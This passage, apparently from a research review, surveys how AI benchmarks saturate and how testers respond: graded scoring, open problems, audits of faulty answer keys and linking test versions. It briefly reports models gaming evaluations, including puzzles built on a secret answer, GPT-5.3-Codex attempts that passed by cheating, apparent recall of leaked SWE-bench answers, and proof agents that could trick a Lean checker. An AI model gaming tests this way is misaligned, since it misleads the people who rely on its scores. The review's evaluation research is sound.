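A problem-setter can defeat rivals by relying on a secret instead of setting a good problem, as Fior tried to do with dal Ferro's method. The Token Games requires proposers to supply a solution, but this only partly prevents the tactic, because a proposer can choose the answer first and build the puzzle around it. GPT-5.4 beat Grok 4.20 with six lines of code that in effect required finding a factor of a huge number. GPT-5.4 had started from a famous prime, 2^127 − 1, so it didn't have to find the factor itself. GPT-5.5 wrote 27 puzzles based on elliptic-curve cryptography, a subject no other entrant used.

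Henniger and Poesia tested how common such secrets were by asking each model to solve its own puzzles again without its notes. Their counts imply that proposers could solve about 77% of the puzzles that an opponent had failed to solve, so most wins did not depend on a secret. The other 23% may include secrets, though a model can also fail on a second attempt by chance.

That safeguard would matter much more if the models could run code. A proposer could then pick a random string, compute its cryptographic hash (a fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse) and ask for the string. Every solver would fail, so the contest would stay hard but no longer rank solvers. Requiring a fresh copy of the proposer to solve the puzzle from the statement alone would prevent this.

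MathDuels has no such rule. Its verifier removes ill-posed problems, but a model's rating as an author rises most when no model can solve its problem, whether the problem requires deep reasoning or an obscure fact. Problems must have a single checkable answer and are spread over six areas, which somewhat limits how much a model can gain from obscurity.

The hints in Environment Duels are meant to show that a game is hard for a good reason, since a player who understands the idea behind it should win. But a hint can also make up for information that the game unfairly hides. From the flagged starting position in Qwen's faulty game, none of the nine models won without the hint and eight won with it, which is an almost perfect result by the contest's measure.

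Jin and colleagues also tested whether models learned anything useful from the games. They trained copies of Qwen3.8-27B on 200 new games from each of four authors and tested them on five other benchmarks. Games by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose games were the hardest in the contest, raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol's raised it by 2.0. The gains were largest for the author whose hints had helped Qwen most and smallest for the one whose hints had helped it least. With only four authors, the top and bottom would both match by chance about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence for using hints to measure quality, but stronger evidence against judging authors by difficulty alone.

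Models may also set problems that are too similar. Eight of the nine models that set problems used rules based on odd and even numbers, or a close equivalent, without being asked to, and DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 independently wrote very similar games about broken cooling systems. A contest with such similar problems can repeat Fior's mistake on a larger scale, since a model that learns a few common designs could solve many of them.

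*Ask-E* (2026) gives a model credit for writing a question that some models solve and others fail. A question that every model fails earns no more than one that every model solves, which removes the reward for impossible problems. A model could still earn credit by asking about an obscure fact that only some of the others know, so the variety and subject matter of the questions would need checking too.

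## Scoring work beyond the best known answer

Most of the methods so far mark an attempt right or wrong, so once the leading models pass nearly everything, the tester has to find harder problems. On some tasks, the tester can instead measure how good an answer is, for example by a program's running time or a delivery route's length. If two models both beat the best human solution, the tester can still see which beat it by more.

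Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that much of what testers call saturation comes from the scoring, not the tasks. They rescored published results from eight benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. They found that pass/fail scoring is too coarse to separate close rivals and also gives no credit for beating the reference solution.

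### Gaps smaller than the tests' errors

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks. On 1 September 2026, its top ten agents were within 3.6 points of one another. Adjacent agents in the ranking were usually 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, which is one or two tasks, and never more than 1.4 points apart. Dong and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the 45 pairs, using a statistical test that reliably detects gaps of about 6 points. The agents still had room to improve, since together they had solved only 91% of the tasks.

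The benchmark's own tests also accept some wrong solutions. When other researchers strengthened the tests, the new versions rejected 17.7% of the typical agent's accepted solutions. This share varied by about 2 points between agents, several times the usual gap between neighbours in the ranking, which was enough to change their order. Correcting the results reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs whose scores differed. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was mostly noise both before and after the correction. The correction did help with coarser comparisons, shrinking the group of agents indistinguishable from the leader from 23 to five.

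More tasks, more attempts and better tests would all reduce this problem, but they would not help with the second fault, which appears when models do better than the reference.

### Why raising the bar does not help

ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find, and better solutions earn more points. Dong and colleagues sorted its top ten models into tiers. Going down the ranking, they started a new tier at the first model that was significantly worse than the leader of the current one. Ranked by contest score, the ten models formed three tiers. Dong and colleagues then marked the same answers pass or fail, using the median human contestant as the standard. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and all ten fell into a single tier. Nearly half of all the models' answers beat the median human, but pass/fail marking doesn't record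 by how much.

The obvious remedy is to raise the standard. To test this, the researchers split the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, and applied several scoring rules to both groups.

| Scoring rule | Tiers in earlier top ten | Tiers in later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
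| Pass at a level tuned to the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Partial credit up to the median human | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass levels per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Clipped log-ratio | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Requiring models to match the contest winner separates the later models slightly better, but 89% of the earlier models then score zero on every task, and 73% of the later ones score zero. A single pass level is informative only for models whose ability is close to it, just as an item is most informative when its difficulty matches a model's ability. Partial credit below the reference doesn't help separate the later models either, because the strongest have already passed it.

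The experiment changes the pass level on fixed tasks, whereas a real new version of a benchmark would also bring new tasks. Forty contests is a small sample, and Dong and colleagues consider only the finding of at least two tiers robust. The comparison still shows that the marking had discarded information the existing tasks held about the strongest models. The result for six pass levels is also useful, because a tester who can't justify an exact numerical score can get much of the benefit by using several thresholds.

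### Deriving the clipped log-ratio

Dong and colleagues recommend the last rule in the table. Let J be the measured quantity, such as a program's speed. The score also uses two fixed values of J. The baseline, J_base, earns 0, and the value for a strong reference solution, J_ref, earns 1.

The score should not depend on whether the tester measures time in seconds or minutes, so it can use only the ratio x = J/J_base. Improvements made one after the other should also add up. If one change doubles a program's speed and another triples it, the credit for both should equal the credit for a sixfold gain:

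f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm, k log x. Setting the score of the reference to 1 fixes the multiple at k = 1/log(J_ref/J_base), which gives

score = log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)

Results worse than the baseline score 0, and the maximum score per task is 3. An answer that fails a separate validity check also scores 0, however fast it is.

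Suppose a database query takes 80 seconds at the baseline and the reference solution reduces this to 20, a fourfold gain. A model that reaches 5 seconds makes the query 16 times as fast as the baseline, so its score is log 16 / log 4, or 2. The next table compares this with other ways of scoring the same results.

| Time | Gain in speed | Pass/fail | Partial credit, capped | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
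|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 0.8× | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 s | 2× | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 20 s | 4× | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 s | 16× | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 s | 80× | 1 | 1 | 26.3 | 3 |

The linear score also rewards work beyond the reference, but one exceptional result can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the log-ratio score.

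The limit of 3 keeps weak references from inflating scores. Without it, if the reference were only 1.001 times as fast as the baseline, doubling the baseline's speed would earn almost 700 points. One such task in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up existing software, would have supplied a third of the total score. The exact limit matters little on ALE-Bench, where it affects 4% of results. If it affected many results, the tester would need a better reference solution.

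The logarithm follows from requiring successive gains to add up, which is a choice. Cutting a wait from 80 seconds to 40 gets the same score as cutting it from 2 seconds to 1, although the first saves the user far more time. The rule also works only for quantities with a true zero. For measures without one, such as many scores in machine-learning contests, Dong and colleagues use a linear score with the same limits.

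### Where graded credit did not help

Five of the benchmarks had published numerical results for each task, so Dong and colleagues could score the same attempts under different rules. The table shows how many tiers the top ten models, or all seven for SWE-fficiency, fell into under each rule.

| Benchmark | Attempts that beat the reference | Pass/fail | Partial credit, capped | Graded, with room above |
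|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | – |

Graded credit helped a lot only on ALE-Bench. AlgoTune, which asks models to speed up numerical programs, gained a tier, but its saturation index hardly changed. On SWE-fficiency, most of the benefit came from partial credit for work below the reference. Its official score is also continuous, but it put all seven models in one tier because it is a kind of average that failed tasks dominate. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests, pass/fail marks already separated the leaders well, and graded credit blurred the differences because a few contests produced extreme values. Few attempts at METR's tasks beat the reference, and the published scores are capped at the reference anyway. Graded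 credit therefore helps mainly on tests where the best models have overtaken the reference.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out from the command line, was designed for pass/fail marking, but 18 of its 89 tests measure a quantity, compare it with a threshold and then discard it. Dong and colleagues had four models attempt 13 of these tasks three times each, and changed the tests only to print the measurement. Pass/fail marks could not separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task to speed up a financial calculation, all three passed every attempt, but Opus 5 achieved a median speedup of 10.9 times, while the other two achieved 1.3 times, about the same as the reference solution.

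Large differences on single tasks did not add up to a clear overall ranking. Graded results separated one more pair of models, Opus 5 and Gemini, than pass/fail marks did. That difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at passing attempts, and three attempts per task are too few for a firm conclusion. Unusual values in the printed numbers also made two attempts by a fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, stand out, and both had passed by cheating.

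A pass mark also doesn't show differences in cost. Among four of the tied leaders on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the median cost of an attempt ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. Dong and colleagues advise reporting cost separately from quality. When they combined the two on ALE-Bench, the later models ranked partly in reverse order of their contest ratings, so the combined score mostly rewarded low cost.

### One problem from The Endless Exam

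Zhang applies uncapped scoring to mathematics in The Endless Exam. Its 69 construction problems come from 14 families, and no problem has a known optimum.

In one problem, the model must list the links of a network with as many points as possible. Each point may have at most four direct links, and a path of at most five links must connect any two points. A program checks that no point has too many links, finds the shortest path between every pair of points, and counts the points if the network is valid. A second program, with separately written checks, does the same. Scoring a network this way doesn't require knowing the largest possible one.

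The best published network has 364 points. GPT-6 Astra, working without tools, submitted a valid one with 203, so it scored 203/364, or 0.56. A network with 400 points would score 1.10. There is a limit in this case, since one point has at most four neighbours, each of those leads to at most three new points, and so on for five steps:

1 + 4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324 = 485

The score therefore cannot exceed 485/364, or about 1.33. The true limit is a little lower, because mathematicians have proved that no network of 485 points obeys the rule.

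Testers make the problem harder by changing a number in the rule. With three links per point, the record rises from 38 points for paths of up to four links to 1,250 for paths of up to ten. Astra's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.30 over that range, although all its networks were valid. But larger problems are not reliably harder. With four links per point, Astra scored 0.53 at a path limit of five, 0.98 at six and 0.15 at seven. Its network for the limit of six had about 730 points and would also have been valid for seven, with a score of 0.55. Each of these figures comes from a single attempt, so testers need several attempts at each size before they conclude that such a drop shows a limit of ability.

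### Bunching at the human record

For 30 of the 69 problems, the reference is a published record. Without tools, the models' average scores on these problems ranged from 0.07 to 0.76. Zhang then gave three models code execution and web access, and the scores bunched just below 1:

| Model, high effort | Average without tools | Average with tools | Records matched | Records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
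| GPT-6 Astra | 0.76 | 0.998 | 29 of 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.57 | 0.985 | 23 of 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.25 | 0.961 | 23 of 30 | 0 |

Models can score above 1, but their scores most likely bunch at 1 because they found published constructions online and copied or rebuilt them. Luna averaged 0.26 on the seven network problems without tools and matched the record exactly on all seven with them. Independent searches would more often end somewhat below the record or, occasionally, above it. Exact matches are weaker evidence of copying or rebuilding in problem families where the answer is a small whole number. For example, one problem asks for as many number grids of a certain kind as possible, and the record is four.

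Zhang acknowledges that web access lets models retrieve published work. A trial with code but no web access would help to show how much of the gain came from retrieval, though models could still use constructions they remember from training.

The other 39 problems use references that Zhang produced with standard algorithms. With tools, Astra and Opus 5.5 each beat 33 of these references. Some of the references may be weaker than constructions already in the literature, so beating one doesn't mean that a model has discovered anything.

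Bunching at a record differs from saturation at a fixed ceiling because the first model to beat the record will immediately score higher. But the improvement may be small. One problem asks how far one can colour the whole numbers from 1 upwards with eight colours so that no colour contains two numbers and their sum, where the two may be the same number. A method from 2000 reaches 5,041, and mathematicians set records of 5,286 in 2021 and 5,362 in 2026. If 5,041 scores 1, the 2026 record scores only 1.06. Exact counts can register such a gain, but a few very large gains on other problems could easily outweigh it in the overall score.

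That already happens in the overall score, where Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 180 to 143. One problem asks for a large set of strings made of the digits 0, 1 and 2, subject to a rule about any three of them. Zhang's reference has 3^9 strings, Astra found 3^11 and Opus 5.5 found 3^12, so Astra scores 9 on this problem and Opus 5.5 scores 27. That difference accounts for 18 of the 37 points in Opus 5.5's lead. On a base-3 logarithmic scale, the three results would be 9, 11 and 12. Opus 5.5 would still be ahead, but a single problem would have far less influence.

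### Unsolved problems as tests

The most direct way to measure work beyond the best known answer is to use problems that nobody has solved. A model can't have memorised a solution, and nobody has to keep one secret.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection that Epoch AI expanded to 50 problems in July 2026, relies on programs that can check a solution without a known answer to compare it with. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians had failed to find one, but a program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after a team of three people and Claude reported a solution.

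Such verifiers are hard to write. Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers might have rejected correct solutions, and another because the smallest counterexample might be too large for the program to check. It dropped two more because a solution would not have been important enough. It can also be hard to decide who deserves credit for a solution. Epoch AI first credited humans with solving a problem about a symmetry group called M23, because the team that worked on it said nobody could draw a sharp line between their ideas and the AI's. It later added a "human + AI" label for such cases. These results are weak evidence for comparing models, because other models did not get the same help.

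Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that a fixed list provides a "denominator", meaning that readers can see how many problems AI has failed to solve as well as how many it has solved. News of solved problems doesn't show this. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, also fixes the conditions under which models attempt the problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his website, which collects questions posed by Paul Erdős. Each model works alone, with a budget of $300 per problem, and has to write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

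Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had long hoped that clearing away the obscure problems would leave a core of difficult ones that marked the limits of mathematical knowledge. At first the 68 looked like such a core. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four systems solved none. A difference of two problems could easily be chance, so the test ranked those systems no better than the contest-winner standard ranked ALE-Bench's earlier models.

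It did not stay that hard for long. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in a single release, including many of the 68. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, which typically used about three hours of ordinary computing on each result. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the results. Mathematicians have to read the others to score them, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

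*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. The October release alone offered proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest, according to Leech and colleagues. However, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate at which old lists of problems get solved a crude measure of progress.

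Testers can also use an open problem only once. After someone publishes a solution, later models can read it or learn it in training, so their success no longer shows that they could have found it. Mathematicians will keep posing new questions, but a new conjecture lacks the main evidence that an old one is hard, which is that many capable people have tried it and failed. Construction problems stay useful for longer, because each new record gives the next model a new mark to beat.

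### Which kinds of reasoning have a quantity

Graded scoring suits work that aims to make something larger, smaller, faster or more accurate, such as speeding up programs, planning routes and schedules, fitting models to data, and constructing mathematical objects. Graded scoring also allows the use of some problems that don't suit pass/fail tests. A program can't quickly confirm that a route is the shortest possible, but it can measure two routes and give more credit to the shorter one.

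Such tasks may reward computing power as well as reasoning, because a model can sometimes improve its answer by searching longer. Zhang found that in eight of his 14 families, running his standard algorithms for 600 seconds instead of 10 improved their results by less than 10%. These families suit a reasoning test better than those in which longer brute-force searches keep improving the results, though a model that can use code may devise a better search.

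Most questions in current reasoning benchmarks have no such quantity. An AIME answer is marked right or wrong, with no credit for being close. Bug fixes and tasks in office programs are usually scored the same way. Dong and colleagues found no measured quantity in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of desktop software, and 20 from τ²-bench, another agent benchmark. With samples this small, up to 10 or 15% of the tasks in each benchmark could still have one. A tester can sometimes restate the task, as SWE-fficiency does by asking for faster software instead of a repair, but the new task tests a different skill. Reports and other written work are even harder to score this way, because they usually have neither a reliable validity check nor a single number to improve.

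Partial progress can be scored for some proofs but not others. Another result in OpenAI's October release was a proof that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. A partial proof of that has no obvious score. But many theorems establish a bound, and a tighter bound is a better result. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all lie on the line at 1/2. Before October, nobody could rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the edge of the strip. A proof in the October release showed that none lies beyond 7/8, and the November proof lowered the bound to 1/2, which cannot be improved.

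## Checking the new tasks and comparing scores across versions

Only some reasoning tasks can be scored by measuring a quantity, such as a running time or the size of a network. The rest depend on an answer key, so anyone who makes a test harder has to check that the new answers are right. They also have to relate the new scores to the old ones, because the percentages alone don't show whether a model that scores 57% on the harder version is stronger than one that scored 88% on the old version.

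### Why wrong keys collect among hard problems

Selecting problems that models fail also selects problems with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to them are marked as failures. If 50 of 1,000 candidate problems have wrong keys, and models fail all of these and 10% of the other 950, the tester keeps 50 faulty problems and 95 sound ones. The faulty share rises from 5% to 34%. It was 21% in the earlier example, where models failed 20% of the sound problems.

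In general, if a fraction f of the candidates is faulty and models fail a fraction h of the sound ones, then

faulty share of the retained problems = f / (f + (1 − f)h)

The share rises as models improve, even if the people who write the problems are as careful as before. With f fixed at 5%:

| Sound problems that models fail | Faulty share of the retained problems |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
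| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 84% |

Models sometimes match a wrong answer key, by making the same mistake as the author or by remembering the key, so the true shares are slightly lower. Checkers can also remove many of the faults after the filter, but the batch they receive is much worse than the one the writers submitted.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that models would fail. About 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to reviewers. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, they would have made up about 27% of the questions under review. The Decoder reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have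 to check its accuracy in full.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's text-only biology and chemistry questions in 2025. It judged that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them (±3.7 points). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Only a few atoms of oganesson have ever existed, and theory predicts that it would be a solid rather than a gas.

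The exam's organisers then ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions. A revised version of their preprint, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answer keys. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, so the counting rule explains much of the difference between the two audits. A disagreement also doesn't always mean the key is wrong, because the dissenting expert may be mistaken.

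*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts reviewed each question, its answer key and its worked solution, and several models attempted the question eight times. A second group of experts then made the decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, so these counts don't show that three quarters of the keys were wrong.

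One faulty question was about a technique for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the large model accepts a draft from an exact copy of itself. The answer key gave a rate below 100% because of rounding differences in the hardware, but the algorithm as defined always accepts such a draft.

The next table shows the effect on seven models. The last two columns cover only questions whose statement or key changed.

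| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
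| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most of these models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. That implies that about a quarter of the text questions had a faulty statement or key, which is close to the rates in the other two audits. (Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max have identical original scores in both columns, which may be a copying error.)

Every model also did better on the changed questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. We would expect this if many of those questions had passed the original filter because their keys were wrong, and were never especially hard. Another possible reason is that the new keys favour models' answers, which Zhai and colleagues used as evidence when they repaired the keys. These researchers all work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals.

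The corrections did not change the models' ranking, although DeepSeek moved from 5.1 points behind Qwen to 1.8. Wrong answer keys can distort a score badly and still leave the order of models intact, at least when the models are this far apart. They matter more when scores are near the maximum, because they may account for most of the best models' answers that are still marked wrong.

The same study suggests a cheap way to find them. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. The model had often stated high confidence in answers that were wrong under the old key. A tester with little money for experts could start with the questions on which several strong models confidently give answers that differ from the key.

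### Coding tests that fail correct code

Programming benchmarks grade solutions with tests instead of an answer key, and the tests can be wrong too. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real fixes to open-source software, and the hidden tests were part of the original fixes. Three experts reviewed each candidate task before the benchmark's release in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

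The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). About a third of the audited tasks had tests that required details the task never mentioned. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working fix fails if it uses another name. Roughly another fifth had tests for features missing from the description.

If the other 362 tasks are sound, the 82 faulty ones are 16% of the benchmark but 59% of the part that is hard for a strong model. An honest model that never guessed a hidden detail could then score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

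That limit doesn't hold for a model that has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning referred to a later version of the software that included the required detail. A score above the limit therefore suggests that answers may have leaked.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in February. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July. The post reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Of these, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 to be broken, and engineers working in groups of five judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

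The best model had already passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%, so the broken tasks don't limit scores to about 70%. If the engineers were right, at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some broken tasks are easier to pass because their tests are weak and accept an incomplete repair, which the engineers gave as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 36 of the other 180 or so broken tasks, whose faults should mostly cause good work to be rejected. It may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, or remembered them.

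So a model can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are faulty, but scores in this range mix skill with guessing and recall in unknown proportions. The true fault rate could also be higher, because the people and agents reviewed only what the filter had flagged. A filter for suspicious failures is likely to miss tests that wrongly accept a solution.

### When nobody can check the key

Software engineers are fairly easy to find. Zhai and colleagues had more trouble with physics, engineering and the humanities. In those fields, they could not settle about two thirds to three quarters of the answer keys they had not accepted at the start. In MathDuels, a leading contestant had to act as verifier.

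Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that the assumptions behind ordinary benchmarks will all fail as models improve. These benchmarks depend on people being able to write questions hard enough for the best models, confirm the reference answers, judge a long answer as a whole, and tell a hard question from an ambiguous one.

It is often easier to confirm a specific error in an answer than to confirm that the answer has none. Mathematicians may not have time to verify a 50-page proof, but they can check whether a counterexample refutes one of its steps. The proposal therefore counts an answer as correct if no rival model has identified an error in it that holds up when checked.

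A model first writes a question and its own answer. Every other model may object that the answer is wrong, that the question is ambiguous or contradictory, or that the answer omits steps needed to check it. One successful objection removes the question. If no objection succeeds, the other models answer the question, and the model that wrote it either accepts each answer or names a fault in it. The two sides can debate the claim for up to five turns each, and then the models not involved vote. If they disagree, a person decides only that claim.

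Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. The models wrote 352 questions in 44 areas of mathematics and gave 2,464 answers to one another's questions. The human decisions took about 90 hours, or about 15 minutes per question. Ratings based on part of the data predicted 92% of the remaining results, compared with 65% for a forecast that ignored which model was answering. The ratings had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results in three mathematics competitions.

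To simulate a future in which models are more capable than people, the researchers replaced the human judges with weak models. The ranking hardly changed even with GPT-3.5 as judge (the correlation was at least 0.98), which is encouraging because GPT-3.5 was by far the worst at answering the questions. But the test is indirect, because the errors in these debates came from models whose mathematics people could follow. A much stronger model might make errors that no rival notices, or defend them in ways that a weak judge can't see through.

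An answer that nobody refutes can still be wrong. Among pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14 to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% between the leading models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that the method misses fewer errors as models improve. But two strong models can also agree because they make the same mistake, which the contest would not detect.

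The four strongest models formed a single cluster, so the contest separated generations of models better than it ranked the leaders. As in The Token Games, the wide range of entrants also makes high correlations easy to get.

### The price of expert judgement

While people can still check the keys, someone has to pay them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat the ability of a test to separate models as something that wears out and needs constant investment. In their model, an item's contribution is

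φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

where φ is largest when the item's difficulty matches the capability of the best models, and exposure measures how far developers or models already know the item. Rasch information has the same peak. As capability rises, only the hardest items still contribute, and few people can write them.

The model assumes that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty. Its conclusion that replacement becomes ever more expensive follows from that assumption and is not evidence for it. Known prices are consistent with the assumption, rising from $200 per final question for Humanity's Last Exam to $7,500 per problem at Epoch AI's meeting, although the first came from a prize fund and the second was a fee for much longer problems. Rewriting systems such as BenchEvolver may lower the cost of writing items, but people still had to review their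 output.

The argument about incentives doesn't depend on the shape of the cost curve. Suppose an audit costs $100,000 and is worth a total of $300,000 to everyone who relies on a test, but the test's maker would receive only a quarter of that benefit. The maker would lose $25,000 by paying for the audit, so it doesn't. Esposito and Zhang therefore call for public or quasi-public funding. They also recommend keeping current items secret while publishing the procedures used to make them.

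Keeping a test secret slows leaks, but it also keeps out the people most likely to find its faults, unless its owner gives independent auditors access. FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit Humanity's Last Exam because most of its questions were public, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro likewise reported on the public tasks.

### Proof checkers and certificates

For some problems, a program can replace the expert. Lean can check proofs of any length, including proofs of statements that no person has proved.

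The computer doesn't check that the formal statement means what its author intended, so someone still has to read it. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation of a problem about differences can produce an easier theorem or a false one. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows and the problem is trivial. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof but may use definitions that few people know. Marro and colleagues also point out that the computer doesn't check the intended meaning, and they call formal verification "powerful but domain-limited" because many tasks have no complete formal description.

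The software around the checker must also be designed carefully. A model can return a proof of a different theorem, or use a command that tells Lean to accept a gap. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a fixed program therefore restores the original statement, rejects such commands and reruns Lean itself.

A certificate is an object that a program can check quickly, such as values that satisfy a 3SAT instance or the grid that solved the Hadamard problem. It works only for questions that ask for an example. A network with 400 points proves that such a network exists, but not that no larger one does. Questions about causes, diagnoses or the meaning of a text seldom have a certificate.

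Both methods work best in mathematics and programming, as does RLVR. Answer keys in these subjects can stay reliable the longest, but models can also train on the same kind of checkable task. For much of Humanity's Last Exam, neither method can replace a person who knows the subject.

### Putting two versions on one scale

Correcting a test creates a new version, just as making it harder does. GPT-5.2's 43.3% on the corrected exam is higher than Gemini 3 Pro's 40.4% on the original, although Gemini leads on both versions. Scores from different versions can be compared only if the versions are linked.

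The Rasch model uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves its predictions unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each version fitted separately. Marro and colleagues set theirs at the average ability of the models that answer. Even if every model in their next contest were better, the average would still be zero.

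An anchor fixes this, either a set of items that appear in both versions or a model that takes both. Suppose zero on each version's scale is the difficulty of its average item, and treat every item as average to keep the arithmetic simple. An old model scores 88% on version 1, which puts its ability at 2.0, because 1/(1 + exp(−2.0)) is 0.88. The same model scores 38% on version 2, which puts its ability at −0.5 on that version's scale. The model hasn't changed, so version 2 must be 2.5 units harder.

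A new model takes only version 2 and scores 57%, or 0.3 on version 2's scale. Adding 2.5 converts this to 2.8 on version 1's scale, which corresponds to an expected score of 94%. The new model is therefore better than the old model, which scored 88% on version 1.

Shared items give the same result. If their average difficulty is 1.0 on the first scale and −1.5 on the second, the shift is again 2.5. But these items can leak between versions, which makes them seem easier. An anchor model avoids that problem only if its weights and test setup stay the same. A tester can guarantee this for a downloadable model, but not for one that a company may change or withdraw.

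The link also has a margin of error. With 100 items in each version, the standard error of the anchor model's ability is about 0.31 on version 1, where it scored 88%, and 0.21 on version 2, where it scored 38%. The standard error of the shift is therefore about 0.37. If the anchor had scored 98% on version 1, its standard error there would have been 0.71, so a tester should link a new version before the old one is saturated.

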